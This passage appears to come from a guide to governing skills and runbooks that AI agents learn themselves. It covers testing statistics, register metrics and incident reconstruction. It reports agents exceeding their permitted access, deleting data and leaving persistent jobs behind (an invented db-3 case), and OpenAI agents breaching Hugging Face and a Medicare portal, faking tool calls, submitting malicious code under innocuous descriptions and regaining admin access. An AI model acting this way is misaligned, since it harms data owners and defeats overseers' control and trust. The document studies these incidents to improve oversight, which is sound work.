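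Zep never executes a candidate skill. Chalef and colleagues consider doing so impractical because Zep would need a safe test environment and login details for every customer's systems. Customers can instead require tests, run them on their own systems and send in the results. The candidate then stays inactive until it passes. Without such tests, Zep may activate a skill whose steps all come from successful runs, although nobody has yet followed the skill as written.

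Later results change how high a skill appears in search:

w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) ÷ (k + t)

Here n is the number of separate successes behind the skill, t is the number of later uses with a confirmed outcome, s is how many of those succeeded, and k is a constant that sets how much the original evidence counts. With n = 1 and an invented value of k = 4, a new skill starts with a weight of 0.5. Two failures and one success lower it to 3/7 ≈ 0.43. A low weight makes the agent less likely to see the skill but doesn't withdraw it, so an agent that deletes files needs a separate suspension rule. Zep can automatically retire a new, unused skill.

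To test the service, Chalef and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempt the tasks in three benchmarks. Zep wrote skills from Opus's successful attempts, and three cheaper models then did the same tasks with and without them. The skills raised scores by 4.5 to 18.8 points in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark.

This mostly shows that a cheaper model can repeat what a stronger one has already done. In a set of banking tasks, the gain was 17.0 points on tasks the strong model had always completed and 0.6 points on tasks it had never completed. The best evidence for new situations comes from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Skills from a small model's own runs raised its success in unfamiliar rooms from 74.6% to 82.8%, even when its prompt already contained a suitable example. The tests are the company's own. In the three main benchmarks,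 the agents with skills also had a longer prompt and an extra tool, and the experiments didn't separate the effects of these from the effect of the skills.

### 18 successes against 17

Suppose the operator runs 20 cleanups with the runbook and 20 without it. The cleanup succeeds 18 times with the runbook (90%) and 17 times without it (85%), a difference of 5 percentage points.

For a single pass rate p from n runs, Li and colleagues calculate a 95% interval as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two separate groups, the two variances add up:

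standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.85 × 0.15/20) ≈ 0.104

95% interval = 0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.104 ≈ −0.15 to +0.25

The runbook could therefore do anything from lowering the success rate by 15 points to raising it by 25. The formula is only approximate with so few runs, but a more exact method would also not show whether the runbook helps or hurts. At these success rates, narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 335 runs in each group.

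Rare harm is even harder to rule out. If the agent deletes no backups in 20 runs, the true rate of deletion could still be almost 14%, by the same calculation as for the 50 restarts of reportd. The operator would learn more from a few trials that force the agent to reach step 4 than from many ordinary runs.

These results give the operator no good reason to approve a runbook that needs root access. It can stay in draft while the operator examines the two failures that occurred with it and the three that occurred without it. If the runbook prevented one kind of failure but caused another, a corrected version might be worth testing.

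### Figures that show sound growth

A few shares of the register say more than its length. For a team with 60 artefacts in use or available for use, a monthly summary could be:

| Figure | Example | What a low share suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed in the current version | 45 of 60 (75%) | The agent is changing its own instructions faster than people read them |
| Used in the past 90 days | 24 of 60 (40%) | Many artefacts are clutter, or the agent can't find them |
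| Tested since the last system change | 9 of 60 (15%) | Old procedures may no longer suit the system |
| Better with than without in a trial | 4 of 60 (7%) | Nobody knows whether most of the artefacts help |

The figures are most useful together. If 24 artefacts are in use and only nine have been tested since the last change, at least 15 of those in use have not. The operator should start by testing any of these that can delete files.

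None of the shares works well as a target. A team could reach 100% reviewed by approving everything without reading it. Low use doesn't always mean low value. A runbook for restoring a database may go unused for a year and still be essential, so it needs regular testing. The team can retire the tenth copy of "disk cleanup".

Retiring artefacts can be a sign of progress. *SkillOS* (2026) trained a model to manage a collection of skills for other agents. Those agents did better than agents with no memory or with other memory systems, and the paper attributes this to managing and revising the skills rather than keeping a fixed collection. A register that shrinks from 60 artefacts to 35 may therefore have improved, provided the team tested the 35 it kept.

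## Reconstructing an incident from the records

On 5 November 2026, a month after the cleanup on db-2, the operator asks the agent to free space on db-3. The agent loads version 2 of "disk cleanup". Deleting the debug logs and restarting reportd leaves the disk 79% full, so the agent reaches step 4 for the first time and empties /srv/scratch. The billing team had put an export there two days earlier, and the nightly backup skips that directory. The next morning, a billing analyst reports that the export is missing.

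The operator can investigate in seven steps:

1. Stop the agent and preserve the logs.
2. Build one timeline from all the systems involved.
3. Mark the gaps.
4. Establish what people had authorised.
5. Find every affected target.
6. Find the learned artefacts involved and every other run that used them.
7. State what the records can't establish.

### Stopping the agent without losing evidence

The run on db-3 has ended, but the agent is working on two other servers. The operator blocks new calls and suspends both versions of the runbook, but doesn't delete them or rebuild db-3, because either would destroy evidence. The operator then copies the harness log, the approval log, db-3's audit records, the register entries and svc-agent's files to storage that the agent's account can't change.

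The operator first secures the records that expire soonest. If the team keeps full outputs for 30 days, those from the original run on 5 October were deleted on 4 November. Those from the run that produced version 2 would be deleted on 11 November, so the operator suspends routine deletion.

### One timeline from several clocks

The harness recorded the deletion of the debug logs at 10:09:05, and db-3 recorded it at 10:10:40. The restart of reportd shows the same difference, so db-3's clock is 95 seconds fast. The operator subtracts 95 seconds from db-3's entries for that morning and merges them with the rest:

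| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 Oct, 14:09 | run-0412 on db-2 saves version 1 of the runbook | Harness, register |
| 12 Oct, 09:40 | run-0431 on db-3 saves version 2 | Harness, register |
| 3 Nov, 16:20 | The billing team copies its export to /srv/scratch | db-3 audit |
| 5 Nov, 10:02 | j.ortiz asks for space on db-3; run-0498 loads version 2 | Harness |
| 5 Nov, 10:12 | j.ortiz sees a call that clears reportd's cache, and allows `find … -delete` for the rest of the session | Approval log |
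| 5 Nov, 10:16 | The agent deletes 212 files in /srv/scratch | Harness; db-3 audit has the first 180 |
| 5 Nov, 10:17 to 10:19 | **Gap:** no audit records from db-3 | db-3's count of lost records rose by 640 |
| 6 Nov, 09:20 | The analyst reports the missing file | Ticket |

The gap has its own row so that nobody mistakes it for two quiet minutes.

### What people had authorised

j.ortiz requested the cleanup, but nobody had approved version 2 of the runbook. The team's rules by then allowed draft runbooks only in tests. The harness on db-3 still had its old settings and loaded the draft anyway.

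It is less clear whether the deletion broke the team's rule of "no deletion without prior approval". j.ortiz had allowed `find … -delete` for the session, but only after seeing a call on a cache directory. The agent complied if the rule accepts session permissions, but not if it requires approval of the exact files. Either way, the team has a permission to narrow and a setting to correct, and it would miss both if the account recorded only the deletion.

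### Other servers and other runs

The register shows that three runs loaded the runbook: run-0431 and run-0498 on db-3, and run-0466 on db-5. Disk usage on db-5 fell to 72% after the restart, so step 4 didn't run there. The operator confirms this from db-5's records.

A search for "/srv/scratch" in svc-agent's files then finds `cleanup.sh`, which run-0431 created along with a job that runs it every Sunday. Neither is in the register. The job ran three times in October and November without reaching step 4, and it is due again in less than two days. The operator disables the job at 11:35 and searches the other servers for copies.

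Three questions remain open, and the account should name the record that could have answered each:

- **Did svc-agent change anything else during the gap?** A comparison with the previous night's file list shows no other losses. It can't reveal a file that someone created after that list and the agent then deleted. The lost audit records could have.
- **Did the runbook cause the deletion?** The log supports only "consistent with", because nobody has run trials with and without the runbook.
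- **Why did the agent write step 4?** The full outputs of run-0412, which might have shown this, have expired.

### 1.2 million entries and 1,300 transcripts

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much harder these steps become at scale. According to OpenAI, its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three researchers received about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long.

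Three people couldn't read all the records, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents wrote over a thousand pages. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious code change under an innocuous description.

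GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. They spot-checked its work and expect that some errors remain. They say they couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

The investigators' test for missing records is worth copying. They took messages from the board and looked for the transcripts that had produced them. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When it repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack, it could trace only 25% of them, and it estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the real activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for use of the board. The investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action and six more to a likely agent. They discovered that agents had faked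 some tool calls only after they had this larger set.

An operator could pick 100 random deletions from a server's audit log and look for the agent action behind each. If the operator finds it for 93 of them, the share of all deletions that can be traced to an agent action is probably between 86% and 97%.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues worked out the action times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and estimated the times in between. When they hid known times and estimated them again, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. The test drew disproportionately on stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere could be larger.

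Several things remained uncertain:

- The faked tool calls that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but better ones would be harder to detect.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but can't exclude it.
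- Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that no removal affected their conclusions except where they note it.

### Warnings that nobody connected

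OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem well before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a security evaluation. On-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and replaced it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

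Staff had the alerts, so more logging wouldn't have solved this. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

Replacing the server also didn't remove what the agents had learned. The main model in the attack had trained while agents could use the earlier board, and on 8 July its agents built a new one. OpenAI thinks training had probably made them more likely to think of doing so. On 19 July, agents from a different model found code and key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. The forgotten Sunday job on db-3 is a much smaller example of the same problem.

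Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence of its own role only on 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for exposed credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

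### 84 days to a public inbox

The attack led OpenAI to review older activity, and in mid-August it found that an agent had entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's statement, OpenAI emailed a public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the access and almost four weeks after the discovery. Staff read the email the next day, reported it to the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

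The government hadn't noticed the access either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The extent of the incident was also unclear in late September. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, authorities said the agent had written files to an internal server, and they were examining three other systems. OpenAI said the agent had accessed only aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Neither the authorities nor OpenAI found evidence that it had reached patients' data.

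A shorter incident took place at Meta in March 2026, when an internal agent exposed data for two hours.

### Three delays

The incidents are easier to compare with three intervals:

action to detection = time of detection − time of the harmful action

detection to containment = time of containment − time of detection

containment to full account = time of the account − time of containment

Detection here means the first alert or report that leads to a response. Containment means that neither the agent nor anything it left behind can continue the harm. A full account covers what happened, which targets it affected and what remains unknown.

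| Incident | Action to detection | Detection to containment | Containment to full account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| db-3 (invented) | 23 hours | 2 hours 15 minutes | 3 days |
| Hugging Face | 8 days 7 hours | 5 hours 34 minutes until staff began stopping the runs; new runs fully blocked on 20 July | 37 days, to the reports of 26 August |
| Medicare portal | About 8 weeks | Unknown | Investigation still open in late September |

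The choice of endpoints changes these figures a lot. For Hugging Face, the first delay runs from the first disclosure of its internal data to OpenAI's alert on 19 July. If the alert of 27 June counted as detection, OpenAI would have detected the problem two weeks before the attack. Hugging Face had cut off the agents by 13 July, so the attack on its systems ended before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. Meta's two hours probably combine the first two delays, and the total doesn't show how long each one took.

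**Action to detection.** OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is conjecture in hindsight, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Such a rule might have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, but nobody can say whether it would have prevented the later ones.

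The Medicare case is a stronger argument for earlier review. OpenAI found the access by going through past activity, so its records already contained the evidence. Regularly comparing agents' outside connections with the permitted ones could have found it sooner, though how much sooner is a guess. On db-3, the live view could have shown within seconds that an override had allowed the deletion, but the export would already have been gone.

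In the five and a half hours between the alert of 19 July and containment, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account on OpenAI's systems. Staff had to work out which evaluation was responsible. A run identifier on every action and a stop control for each type of run would probably have helped, and OpenAI says it is building such a control. It's unclear how much time these would have saved, because OpenAI doesn't break down how responders spent those hours. On db-3, finding the unregistered job took 1 hour 45 minutes of the total, and a complete register would have saved most of that time.

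The case for better records is strongest for the period between containment and a full account, because the investigators had to rebuild times and ask repeatedly for missing transcripts. A time on every action and a complete list of runs would have spared them much of that work. Reading the transcripts would still have taken a long time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

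People affected by an incident shouldn't have to wait that long for a first notice. OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving Australian agencies a detailed account, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The operator of db-3 could tell the billing team within half an hour that the agent deleted the export, that no backup exists and that the search of other servers has only begun. The team could then start recreating the export that morning.
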